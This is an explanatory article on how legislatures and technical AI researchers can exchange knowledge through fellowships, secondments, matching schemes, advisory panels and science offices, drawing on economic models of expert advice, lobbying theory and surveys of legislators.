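# Direct two-way channels between legislatures and technical AI researchers

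## What a direct channel between lawmakers and AI researchers is

By June 2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 artificial intelligence (AI) bills that year, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Few people who draft such bills have trained or tested an AI system. Technical AI researchers build, test or study these systems in universities, companies, nonprofits or public institutes, but they seldom hear what a legislative committee is trying to write.

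A direct two-way channel is a standing arrangement in which researchers and lawmakers (or lawmakers' staff) exchange questions and findings directly, so that each can influence the other's work. Examples include a parliament's own science office and a fellowship that puts an engineer in a senator's office. Some writers on AI governance regard the lack of such channels as the main obstacle to workable AI law. Most of the evidence on how these channels perform comes from the US Congress and the UK Parliament and concerns subjects other than AI.

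### Who does the work

Legislators' staff do most of the reading and much of the writing for them. In Congress, each member's personal staff develop legislation, but they also handle press relations, mail, scheduling and casework, which means helping constituents who have a problem with a government agency (Pontius and Bullock, *Congressional Staff*, 2003). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), a study of job advertisements, found that even a counsel, a lawyer in a member's office, typically follows three to nine policy areas.

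*AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 careers guide from 80,000 Hours, explains that committee staff have narrower portfolios and more influence over the text of bills. Each party has its own staff on each committee, as *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) points out, so a researcher who sets out to help a committee may well end up helping only one party's members. Responsibility for AI is also divided among committees. The Senate Commerce Committee handles AI research and industry standards, Senate Judiciary covers deepfakes and algorithmic bias, and the Armed Services committees oversee autonomous weapons.

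Both groups also rely on support agencies, which work for Congress as a whole. The Congressional Research Service compiles overviews and legislative history. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and has a science and technology team of more than 100. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center that drew on more than 140 staffers, scientists, lobbyists and others, found that congressional staff valued the research service but often thought its science reports were shallow because generalists write them. A fourth agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, specialised in science and technology analysis until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

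In parliamentary systems, the executive's civil servants develop much of the policy, so a researcher inside a parliament more often helps members question a bill than write one.

### Where technical knowledge can enter

The first point at which researchers can contribute knowledge is when a legislature decides which issues to take up. One former staffer told the Belfer Center that more than 80% of the work is reactive, and news coverage, constituents and committee business prompt much of it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff now come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. A researcher who reaches an office at this stage can influence which problem it works on, which later contributors mostly can't do.

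Drafting legislation requires a different kind of help, because someone has to define a "frontier model" or specify what a safety test must measure in words that a court can apply and a developer can follow. Staff often consult executive agencies before drafting because the agencies have deep expertise. They do so less when the other party controls the executive, for fear of revealing their strategy. Outside researchers and companies can then provide the missing expertise.

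Committee staff find witnesses for hearings and help members prepare their questions, so it helps them to know who has run the kind of test under discussion, not just formed opinions about it. Members then amend bills in a committee session known as a markup, on the floor, and finally in a conference between the two chambers. An aide may have very little time to find out whether a changed definition still covers the intended systems, and in practice will ask someone in the building or someone whose number they already have. Oversight comes after a law has passed, when members check how agencies carry it out. For AI, that could mean asking whether an agency's tests can detect the dangers that the law names.

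### What sets a direct channel apart

*New Methods in Creating Transdisciplinary Science Policy Research Agendas* (Akerlof, Allegra and colleagues, 2020) uses "legislative science advice" for every system that brings scientific information to a legislature, including lobbyists and advocacy coalitions. A direct two-way channel is narrower because it lasts beyond a single exchange and also conveys lawmakers' needs to researchers, which affects what they study or build. Suppose a committee wants to require proof that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, but no existing test could supply that proof. In a working channel, a researcher learns this early enough to spend the next year building a better test.

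Lobbying differs from a direct channel in whom it serves, and US law defines part of the difference. The US Senate's compilation of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about legislation, regulation, the running of a federal programme or a nomination. A lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one such contact, and who spends at least 20% of the time worked for that client on lobbying over three months. A professor who explains testing methods to a committee aide twice a year falls well short of that definition. The Act also exempts testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information, but it has no matching exemption for spoken answers, which is a problem for channels that rely on conversation. Because the Act covers anyone "functioning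 in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee, a fellow in a congressional office would seem to be a covered official, whoever pays the fellow's stipend.

According to the US Internal Revenue Service's guidance *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a private foundation can pay for technical advice to a committee without owing tax on lobbying if the committee asks in writing and the advice is available to every committee member. A request from one member does not qualify. A foundation that funds help for individual offices therefore has to avoid lobbying in some other way, for instance by offering nonpartisan analysis.

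Less public information exists about newer technologies, and staff told the Belfer Center that this is why they turn to industry. But a client's interest shapes what a lobbyist tells them. Think-tank briefings can be more independent, but the host usually picks the topic. One former staffer estimated that about 90% of the material an office receives is unsolicited. Witnesses testify by invitation, but a witness who appears only once has no ongoing connection to the committee.

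Expert advice to the executive is easy to confuse with advice to lawmakers, because the same scientists often give both. Federal advisory committees are the main American example. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that Congress creates some of them, but their purpose under the US Code (2023) is to advise officers and agencies in the executive branch. Transformer lists the UK's AI Security Institute and a government department's industry secondments among foreign attempts to close the knowledge gap. Both bring technical people into the executive, so they do little for a member of parliament who has to scrutinise it. Only about 10% of countries have a dedicated science advice body for the legislature, according to Akerlof, Allegra and colleagues.

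### Five forms

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | How long it lasts | What travels in the return direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded fellowship | Usually an outside body | A senior aide in the host office | Several months to over a year, usually full-time | The fellow's knowledge of what offices need, mostly after the term ends |
| Secondment | The home employer or a public research funder | The host team in the legislature, within agreed terms | A fixed term; 24 months part-time in a current UK scheme | Needs that a working researcher takes home every week |
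| Matching scheme | Foundations and research grants | Offices state their needs; an intermediary finds the researchers | No fixed term | Each office's stated needs, before the first meeting |
| Advisory panel | Usually the body that commissions it; members may volunteer | The commissioning body sets the question; the panel agrees the answer | One report, or a renewable term | The questions put to the panel, and what members learn from lawmakers |
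| In-house science office | The legislature | Legislators, through requests or a governing board | Permanent, unless the legislature closes it | Study topics, through the outside experts whom the office consults |

An embedded fellow is an expert who works full-time in a lawmaker's or committee's office for a fixed term. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, paid $96,750 for the 2026 term of its *Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Fellows report to a senior staffer in the office they join, and their duties resemble those of other staff. *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress' list of 2026 placements, includes a fellow with the House Judiciary Committee's minority staff who works on AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance. Another fellow, in a representative's personal office, covers subjects including space, cybersecurity, financial services and education,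 so an AI specialist in a post like that could spend most of the year on subjects other than AI.

In a secondment, an employer lends an expert to the legislature and takes them back afterwards. The UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* describes researchers who spend three days a week in Parliament and the rest in their academic posts. UKERC's *Thematic Research Lead on Infrastructure, Planning and Land Use*, an advertisement for one of these posts, gives the term as 24 months. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, pays for the posts. The University of Aberdeen's *UK Parliament Thematic Research Leads 2024* lists one on AI and digital policy in the 2024 round. In theory, this design is better than a full-time fellowship for carrying information from the legislature back to researchers, because the researcher never stops doing research. American secondments, known as details,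 are mostly one-off arrangements that grow out of a relationship between a legislative office and an institution such as a national laboratory.

A matching scheme connects legislative offices with researchers without placing them in the legislature. Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe the best-studied one, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Its staff first interview an office about its goals and the evidence it lacks. They then assemble researchers with the right expertise, train them in policy work and the lobbying rules, and set up meetings in the hope that the office will stay in contact. Of the five forms, this one does the most to build in communication from lawmakers to researchers from the start, but researchers who learn what an office needs may still not change their research programmes in response.

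Advisory panels consist of outside experts who advise as a body and keep their other jobs. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018) describes such committees as mediators between researchers and policymakers that gather and summarise evidence on a policy question. The expert panels of the US National Academies are thorough but slow. Their volunteers work towards consensus, often for years, and AI models would change a good deal in that time. Money for a report meant for Congress also has to pass through a federal agency first.

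An in-house science office employs its own analysts. How much information flows back from lawmakers to researchers depends on how much the office uses outsiders. The Office of Technology Assessment used them heavily, with professionals on temporary assignment making up 40% of its staff by one estimate that the Belfer Center cites.

All five forms carry some risk of capture, meaning advice or policy that serves the people who supply or fund the expertise instead of the public. The risk is clearest when an outside body pays for someone who works closely with a legislator. It is hard to eliminate for AI because so many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies the rules would govern.

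### Three uses of research

Getting research to a lawmaker does not determine what the lawmaker does with it. Crowley and colleagues distinguish three uses. Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem or its solutions. Instrumental use informs a specific policy decision. Tactical use justifies or attacks a proposal that someone has already taken a side on.

The same finding can be used in all three ways. Many AI proposals contain a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. Suppose researchers show a committee that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. The use is conceptual if staff who had treated the size of a training run as the danger in itself start to ask what a model can do, even if no clause of the bill changes. It is instrumental if the committee rewrites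 the bill so that an agency can revise the threshold every year. It is tactical if a member who opposed the bill all along quotes the finding on the floor as proof that the threshold is arbitrary.

The scheme goes back to the sociologist Carol Weiss, though the labels have shifted. In her 1979 paper, as summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, tactical use had little to do with a study's content. An agency might point to research just to deflect criticism, for example. Weiss put the use of research as ammunition for one side under a separate heading, political use, and thought it could do some good because findings with committed partisans behind them are more likely to make a difference. Crowley and colleagues count such political uses as "tactical", and later studies of legislatures are easier to follow using that broader sense. Weiss also thought that officials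 use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line Carrie Conaway quotes in an essay on Weiss's work. If she was right, officials most often use research in the way that leaves the least evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

This problem is worst for citation records, which count mentions of research in bills and reports. They miss aides who changed their views but cited nothing, and they can make a tactical quotation look like a decision based on evidence. Surveys capture more conceptual use, but they rely on staff describing themselves, and staff know they are expected to value evidence. A formal model can show when a lawmaker ought to believe an adviser, given assumptions about what each wants, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold in a real office.

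Randomised trials are the best way to establish cause. If chance decides which offices get help, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the help. Crowley and colleagues ran such a trial with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, but it dealt with child and family policy. No trial of this kind can show whether the resulting laws were good, or whether offices under heavy lobbying from AI companies would respond in the same way.

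Programme records show where fellows went and whether they stayed in government. The programmes compile these records themselves, and the records seldom show what the same people would have done without a fellowship. Press investigations can uncover money and personal ties that programmes don't advertise. They can establish that a funder had an opportunity to influence a bill, but that doesn't show the bill changed. Evaluations of secondments best explain how a placement works from day to day, but they rely on accounts from hosts and researchers who have reason to think the time was well spent.

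Case histories follow an institution for decades, including how it ended, but so much happens at once that the institution's effect is hard to isolate. The Belfer Center credits a 1982 study by the Office of Technology Assessment with leading Congress to cut more than $60 billion from a synthetic fuels programme. But oil prices were falling in those years, and a new administration already disliked the programme. The study may well have mattered, but we can't tell how much from the sequence of events alone.

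## What theory predicts about expert advice to lawmakers

An argument that circulated on AI safety forums in 2026 goes well beyond the observation that lawmakers and researchers seldom talk. Its proponents hold that the lack of direct feedback loops between the two is the key bottleneck in AI governance. They reason from four premises:

1. People already know enough about the risks of AI, and roughly what kinds of law would reduce them.
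2. Think tanks and advocacy groups pass information one way, from researchers to lawmakers.
3. Researchers therefore don't learn which technical tools a law would need, and nobody builds those tools.
4. Direct contact between lawmakers and researchers would fix this.

As a remedy, they propose an organisation that asks lawmakers what they would regulate if the technology allowed it, gives that question to a technical team, and brings the answer back as a policy proposal.

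### Testing the four premises

Proponents support the first premise with a 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They reason that because the signatories asked for tools, knowledge of the risks can't be what is missing. That may be true of the signatories, but it is much less true of congressional staff whose only instruction is to do something on AI. A lawmaker can also be sure that AI might help someone build a weapon without knowing whether licensing, testing or liability would make that less likely.

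The second premise is too strong, because the Research-to-Policy Collaboration is an intermediary and begins by asking offices what they need. Intermediaries also usefully reduce the number of relationships to maintain. If 100 legislative offices each dealt directly with 50 researchers, they would have 5,000 relationships to maintain, compared with 150 if everyone dealt with one intermediary. Still, most think tanks seem to have little reason to carry requests back to researchers, since their funders and readers reward reports and briefings.

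The third premise has better evidence. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the US and China, and found significant gaps between what they call for and what existing technical tools can do. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarks, signals hidden in AI output so that others can tell a machine made it, which policymakers promoted while it was still uncertain whether they would work. Bucknall also concludes that governance needs communication in both directions, with policymakers setting goals and technical experts working out what is feasible.

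A gap between laws and tools can have different causes. Some tools are missing because the problem is hard, and talking with a committee wouldn't change that. Others may be missing because nobody offered to pay for them. When the EU AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act, asked for evaluations and benchmarks, research groups formed consortia and applied. Critics say this proves that policymakers can direct research whenever they want. Proponents reply that a single call for bids, issued after a law has passed, is a poor substitute for a standing exchange that could have shaped the law. Both points seem fair, but the AI Office is part of an executive and has a budget. A committee aide who needs a new test usually has no research budget and no power to commission work.

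The fourth premise faces the most serious rival explanations, the strongest of which is a lack of political will. Critics point to the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap precaution against home-made pathogens. Specialists have recommended it for years and the technology exists, yet it was still not mandatory in mid-2026. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar point about expertise when he told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies at any level it likes. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians argue for more.

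The two sides disagree about which condition for a working law is less likely to be met. Suppose a testing law will work only if Congress wants it and a usable test exists. If the chance of the first is 10% over five years, the chance of the second is 60%, and the two are independent, the chance of a working law is 6%. Research that raises the chance of a usable test to 80% would raise the chance of a working law to 8%, whereas advocacy that raises the chance of political support to 30% would raise it to 18%. If the starting figures were swapped, the same 20-point gain would help more when it came from research. The "key bottleneck" is the less likely condition, and which one that is probably differs from one law to the next.

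The best defense of feedback loops is that the chance of political support and the chance of having a reliable test are linked and change at different speeds. Support for a law can appear within weeks of an accident, while a reliable test may take years to develop. A test that already works also makes a bill harder to dismiss as unenforceable. Proponents cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, for which American engineers had developed equipment to monitor the gates of missile factories before the negotiators needed it.

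Their other nuclear example supports their case less well. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled partly because nobody could reliably detect underground explosions. In 1960 President Eisenhower expanded a seismology programme, Vela Uniform, to solve the problem, and the research it funded eventually made a ban verifiable. But the treaty came only in 1996, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has not entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified it. Reliable detection was necessary, but politics still delayed a ban for decades. A president also ordered the research and had federal money to fund it.

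Lack of time is the other rival explanation. An aide who covers as many as nine policy areas has to put off other work to meet a researcher, who also loses time for research. So direct contact may well fail even where both sides want it.

Some AI laws depend on tools that don't exist, and in most legislatures it is nobody's job to identify those laws. That is a decent reason to build channels between legislatures and technical researchers, but it doesn't show that the lack of such channels is the main problem in AI governance.

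### Advice from one biased expert

A lawmaker who meets a researcher still needs a reason to believe what the researcher says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this problem, known in economics as "cheap talk". In the model, one person knows a fact that matters for a decision, and another person makes the decision, which affects them both. The informed person can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it.

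Jiang (2025) works through the usual textbook case, with managers and investors, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. The case is easy to adapt to experts and lawmakers. Let *m* be how dangerous some class of AI models is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows *m*. The lawmaker chooses *y*, the strictness of a rule, and wants it to match the danger, so the lawmaker's loss is (*y* − *m*)². The expert wants a rule stricter than the lawmaker's ideal by an amount *b*, the bias, so the expert's loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)².

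Exact reports can't be credible in this setting. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the true danger is 0.40. The expert wants a rule of 0.45 and would report 0.45 if the lawmaker believed every number. But a lawmaker who knows about the bias would subtract 0.05, so the expert would report 0.50 instead. The lawmaker would then subtract more, the expert would raise the report again, and no number would end the cycle.

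Vague reports can survive. Suppose the expert says only which of a few ranges the danger falls in, and the lawmaker picks the midpoint of that range. To exaggerate, the expert now has to jump a whole range, which may produce a rule much stricter than even the expert wants. The ranges hold up if an expert who observes a danger exactly on the border between two of them is indifferent between the two midpoints. Write the borders, or cut points, as *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₙ = 1, where N is the number of ranges. Indifference then requires

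*a*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. Solving from zero gives *a*ᵢ = *i* × *a*₁ + 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*. The last cut point has to equal 1 and the first range has to have some width, which is possible only if

2N(N − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 on the left-hand side and four give 1.2, so three is the maximum. The cut points are about 0.13 and 0.47, and the lawmaker's three possible rules are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An expert who knows the danger is 0.40 would like a rule of 0.45. Truthfully reporting the middle range leads to a rule of 0.30, while exaggerating leads to 0.73, which is further from 0.45, so the expert gives the truthful but vague report.

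Jiang also derives the lawmaker's expected loss, 1/(12N²) + *b*²(N² − 1)/3. Without advice, the lawmaker does best by always choosing 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Cut points | Lawmaker's expected loss | Improvement on no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 | 81% |
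| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, two ranges would make the left-hand side exactly 1, which fails the condition, so the expert conveys no information. A moderately biased expert can still give a good deal of useful advice, which people can easily forget when they argue about who pays whom.

The ranges also vary in width. An expert who leans towards strict rules can be precise when the danger is small but only vague when it is large. The reverse is true of a company scientist who leans towards lax rules, so that scientist's warning that a model is dangerous is much more informative than a reassurance.

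### What bias means for a fellow or a company scientist

In this model, bias is the disagreement that would remain if the expert and the lawmaker knew all the same facts. It has nothing to do with competence, and a sincere person can have a lot of it. Samuel Hammond's example in Transformer is Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips and also has revenue at stake in the rules on chip sales. A fellow's bias could come from personal convictions about AI, hopes for the next job, or a funder's goals, if those goals affect what the fellow wants. The press disputes over fellows' funders are about how much they do. Bias also depends on the listener, so the same safety researcher might have almost none with one senator and a great deal with a senator from the other party.

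Nobody can measure *b* in a real office, and often the office can't even guess it. Jiang describes a later model, by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, of stock analysts who may or may not want to push up a share's price. Investors can't tell which kind they are dealing with, so bad news about a share is credible but good news isn't. By the same logic, a legislative fellow whom colleagues suspect of wanting strict rules should still be believable when calling a risk small, but will struggle to convince them when warning of a large one. If that's right, a fellow with warnings to give has a selfish reason to be open about funding.

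The model assumes a single meeting, so the expert has no reputation to protect. In a standing channel, a fellow who misleads a committee has to keep working with it, which is probably the best theoretical argument for long-lasting channels over one-off testimony. The model also assumes the lawmaker can't verify what the expert says. Jiang contrasts cheap talk with disclosures that must be truthful if the manager makes them at all, in which case silence starts to look suspicious. Some AI evidence is of this second kind, because another team can rerun a published test. A company's internal results are closer to cheap talk unless outsiders get access to the AI model.

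The expert in the model knows the danger exactly, whereas real AI researchers disagree with each other and are often unsure. The lawmaker in the model knows only the odds. Moreno de Barreda relaxed that second assumption by giving the decision maker some independent, unbiased information. The expert may respond by communicating less, and in a wide range of cases the decision maker's own information can't make up for the loss, so both end up worse off. An in-house science office therefore might not improve on what outside experts provide. This result deserves limited weight, however, because in-house analysts can also check experts' claims, which the model doesn't allow.

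The model also omits drafting. If the lawmaker let the expert choose the rule, the expert would set it at *m* + *b*, and the lawmaker's loss would be *b*². With a bias of 0.05, that loss is 0.0025, about a sixth of the loss from listening to advice and then deciding. Something like this happens whenever an office asks a fellow to write the technical definitions in a bill. In the model, this benefits the lawmaker if the bias is small, though voters might reasonably object to an unelected fellow making the choice.

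Lastly, communication in the model goes only from the expert to the lawmaker. The question is fixed, and the lawmaker cannot send a message to change what the expert studies.

### Two experts

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the theory to a decision maker, such as a lawmaker, who consults two perfectly informed experts one after the other. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both never helps, because the lawmaker does at least as well with the better of the two alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both does help, because the second expert gains from correcting the first one's exaggerations. One round of advice from each still won't bring out the whole truth, but adding a chance for rebuttal can.

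This suggests that a second company scientist adds little to a hearing on AI, and that an academic who wants stricter rules would add more, provided the academic and the first scientist can hear and answer each other. It also suggests caution about placing several fellows with the same outlook, even in different offices.

The result applies only partly to real experts. Two experts with the same bias may know different things. If one has trained large models and the other has tried to break into them, a lawmaker can learn something from each. Experts who oppose each other on one question may also be allied on another. A company scientist and a university researcher who disagree about liability may both want the government to pay for more computing power, and a committee that heard only those two would hear nobody counter their shared bias on that point.

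### Help for lawmakers who already agree

All these models assume that lawmakers lack information. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that the real shortage is in their capacity to use it.

Some facts about lobbying are hard to explain as persuasion or vote buying. If lobbying worked by persuasion, lobbyists should spend their time on undecided legislators, but they mostly visit their strongest supporters. If it worked by buying votes, votes should cost far more than they seem to. One careful study of the 1985 farm bill found that farm groups raised their contributions by only about $180 to win a vote. Legislators also give plenty of time to think tanks and nonprofits that have no campaign money and few voters to offer.

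Hall and Deardorff treat lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator cares about several issues, has to work to make progress on any of them, and never has enough staff. A lobbyist is a specialist who can supply policy analysis, information about what other members will do, and labour. The lobbyist picks legislators who already share the goal, and the help lets them do more to achieve it without changing their opinions.

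The form of outside help affects how much AI work a legislative office does. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours and prefers to spend a quarter of its effort, or 10 hours, on AI. If an outside group gives it 10 hours' worth of finished AI work, the office has the equivalent of 50 hours and will want 12.5 of them to go to AI. It therefore cuts its own AI time from 10 hours to 2.5 and moves the rest to other subjects, so 10 hours of help add only 2.5 hours of AI work. If the group instead offers an hour of help for every hour the office spends on AI, and the office still puts in 10 hours, the same amount of help brings the total to 20 hours. Hall and Deardorff compare the first arrangement to a simple grant and the second to a matching grant, and they think the second is closer to how lobbyists work.

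A fellow can be either a simple grant or a matching grant. The TechCongress fellow whose duties range from space to education is largely a simple grant, because the office can use the extra help for whatever it cares about most. A researcher who will help only with AI testing, and only alongside an aide, is a matching grant. A funder who wants more attention for AI should prefer the matching kind, though the office might not.

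If expert help acts as a subsidy to legislators' work, it should lead already sympathetic members to do more (amendments, speeches, negotiation with colleagues) but change few minds. It should go mainly to productive offices, such as those of committee leaders. Scientists should be able to get access without offering money or votes. And because a subsidy goes to one side's work, expert help can shift the balance of effort in a legislature even if it is entirely accurate.

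That last implication matters for AI because companies offer lawmakers plenty of help. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These sums include lobbying on subjects other than AI. On the subsidy account, this money buys labour for offices that already tend to agree with the companies, and members who tend to disagree have to find help elsewhere or go without.

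The theory assumes that legislators have settled goals, which fits AI less well because many are still working out what they want. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to avoid uncommitted members because the help might be wasted, though they allow that lobbying sometimes aims to change minds. A channel with no cause to promote could serve the offices that lobbyists skip. In those offices, persuasion would matter more than the subsidy account suggests, and so would the credibility problem that comes with it.

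### Organisations that answer to both sides

Unlike the economists, who modeled individuals, the political scientist David Guston studied institutions. His *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) describes a kind of body that sits between science and politics. Such a body produces things both sides can use for their own purposes, such as a report that scientists can cite and a committee can base legislation on. It involves people from both sides as well as professional go-betweens. It also answers to each side separately, so scientists can punish it for bad science and politicians can punish it for being useless or partisan.

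The Office of Technology Assessment, with its politically balanced board of legislators, is one of the standard examples. Another is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have funded jointly since 1980 to study air pollution. When industry groups attacked two studies linking fine particles to early death, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. Answering to two opposed funders is roughly the practical equivalent of consulting two experts with opposite biases. However, the institute mainly serves a regulator rather than a legislature, and an AI equivalent would need companies to grant access to something as sensitive as their models.

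*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) proposes three criteria for whether expert advice influences decisions. Salience is relevance to a choice the decision maker faces, credibility is scientific adequacy, and legitimacy is the perception that the process was fair and respected people with different values and interests. In the paper's cases, which came from environmental management and agriculture, the three often conflicted. Suppose a committee has two weeks to decide whether a bill should require a particular safety test. A memo that arrives in time would be salient but not peer reviewed, while a review by a balanced panel would be more credible and legitimate but would arrive after the vote. This conflict is worse for AI than for groundwater management because AI systems change while the panel is meeting.

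These ideas are useful for designing a channel, but they are harder to test than the economic models. The criteria can't explain why a report was used if its use is the reason for calling it salient and legitimate. A fair test would require asking lawmakers of both parties how they see an organisation before anyone knows whether its advice had any effect.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories make different predictions, so evidence can help choose between them. If the main obstacle is missing contact, offices randomly chosen for introductions to researchers should use noticeably more research than offices that get none, even if they had shown little interest before. If the obstacle is political will, introductions should have little effect on those previously uninterested offices. If it is staff capacity, helping an office with its own tasks should work much better than sending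 it more information. The staff capacity theory also predicts that most unsolicited briefings go unread.

The biased-expert model predicts that the same finding will have more effect when it comes from someone whose aims are close to the lawmaker's, and that statements against an expert's known leaning will count most. A test would need to vary the messenger and hold the message constant. The subsidy account implies that fellows and researchers will work disproportionately with members who already care about AI, and that their help will change how much those members do before it changes anyone's votes. Evidence that help regularly turned opponents into supporters would count against this account. If Guston is right about double accountability, a science office that loses one party's trust should be in danger however good its reports are.

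The return direction, from lawmakers to researchers, is the least developed part of this theory, and it requires five steps to succeed. A lawmaker or aide has to state a need in a form that research can answer. "Tell us whether a test can show that a model gives no real help with making a pathogen" might qualify, but "make AI safe" is too vague. The need has to reach a researcher who hasn't already committed the next two years to other work. That researcher must have a reason to take it up, such as a grant, a publication or an employer's approval. The work has to finish while the question is still open, and someone in the legislature has to be there to receive it, even though aides change jobs often. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 17% of the time, compared with 59% if each had a 90% chance. Modest improvements at every step, which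 a standing channel might provide, would therefore help much more than a large improvement at one.

Meetings and praise for mutual learning are weak evidence that lawmakers' needs are influencing research. Better evidence would be a grant call that quotes a committee's question, a new test that its developers trace to a conversation with a legislative aide, or a researcher who switched projects because of what a legislative office needed.

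## What surveys and citation records show about lawmakers' use of research

More than half of US state legislators highly value research evidence, but fewer than a quarter report access to good research, according to a 2013 analysis cited in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). We should expect this gap if the main obstacle is a lack of contact with researchers, rather than a lack of time or desire to use research.

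The other explanations predict much the same answers. An aide with no time to look for studies may well report that good ones are hard to get, and so may a legislator who has no interest in research and would rather blame a shortage of good studies. Most earlier work also relies on self-reports, as Scott and colleagues point out, and few politicians will tell a university researcher that they don't value research.

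The wording of the questions makes this worse. For *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, researchers met Texas legislators or their aides in person and asked five questions about how they use research evidence and six about how much they value it. The answer options ran from "not at all" to "all the time", or from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The same team was about to match these offices with researchers, so an office that wanted the help had a reason to appear enthusiastic about research.

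### Who answers

Low response rates are a second problem. A 2012 telephone survey, which Purtle, Dodson and Brownson describe in *Proceedings of the 8th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, reached 862 state legislators and had a response rate of 50%. Later surveys had much lower rates. *Audience segmentation to disseminate behavioral health evidence to legislators* describes a 2017 survey in which each legislator who did not reply was contacted 29 times by post, email and telephone. Only 475 of 2,902 legislators (16.4%) completed it.

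Suppose half the respondents to a survey like that say they value research. The true share could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the nonrespondents value it, to about 92%, if all of them do. It is presumably far from both extremes, but legislators who like research are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The 2017 survey also barred staff from answering on a legislator's behalf. That makes sense for a study of legislators, but it leaves out the people researchers would mostly deal with.

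Interviews have the opposite strengths. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a health policy study, reports interviews with 24 of the 26 people approached. Half of the interviewees were aides or legislative directors. They thought that nonpartisan research was used most in policy committees and was neglected in the rest of the legislative process. This favours starting a channel with committee staff, although 15 interviewees worked in Democratic offices and only six in Republican ones.

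The Belfer Center's work on Congress has similar limits. Its conversations with staffers, scientists and lobbyists help explain why staff find some science reports shallow, but they don't show how many staff think so. Samuel Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in Congress, "but especially on the right". His think tank runs an AI fellowship for conservative staff, so he is well placed to know but also has a reason to stress the point.

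### What state legislators think about AI

For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed all 7,355 state legislators a survey about AI itself in December 2021. They got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The sample resembled the full population in sex, chamber and length of service, but 65% was Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had formed their opinions with little pressure from voters or lobbyists.

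The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could easily produce a 15-percentage-point gap between the parties. A bigger worry is that the few who replied were unusually interested in AI.

The parties mostly agreed on general questions. Some 96% supported the careful management of AI, but that result is not very informative because few people would oppose it. On a more informative question, which made respondents choose between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks "are a major concern" rather than that they "will not be too difficult to address". Among Republicans, 70% chose "a major concern".

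The parties disagreed about who should do the work, with support for increasing government capacity and expertise in AI about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Many Republicans may therefore see an in-house science office as an expansion of government, even if they would welcome its advice. Fellowships and secondments that need no new public body might meet less resistance, though the survey didn't test that.

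Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On AI policy in general, academic researchers and think tanks, which formed a single group, came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. Both parties ranked this group second on social and ethical questions and third on security and economic competitiveness.

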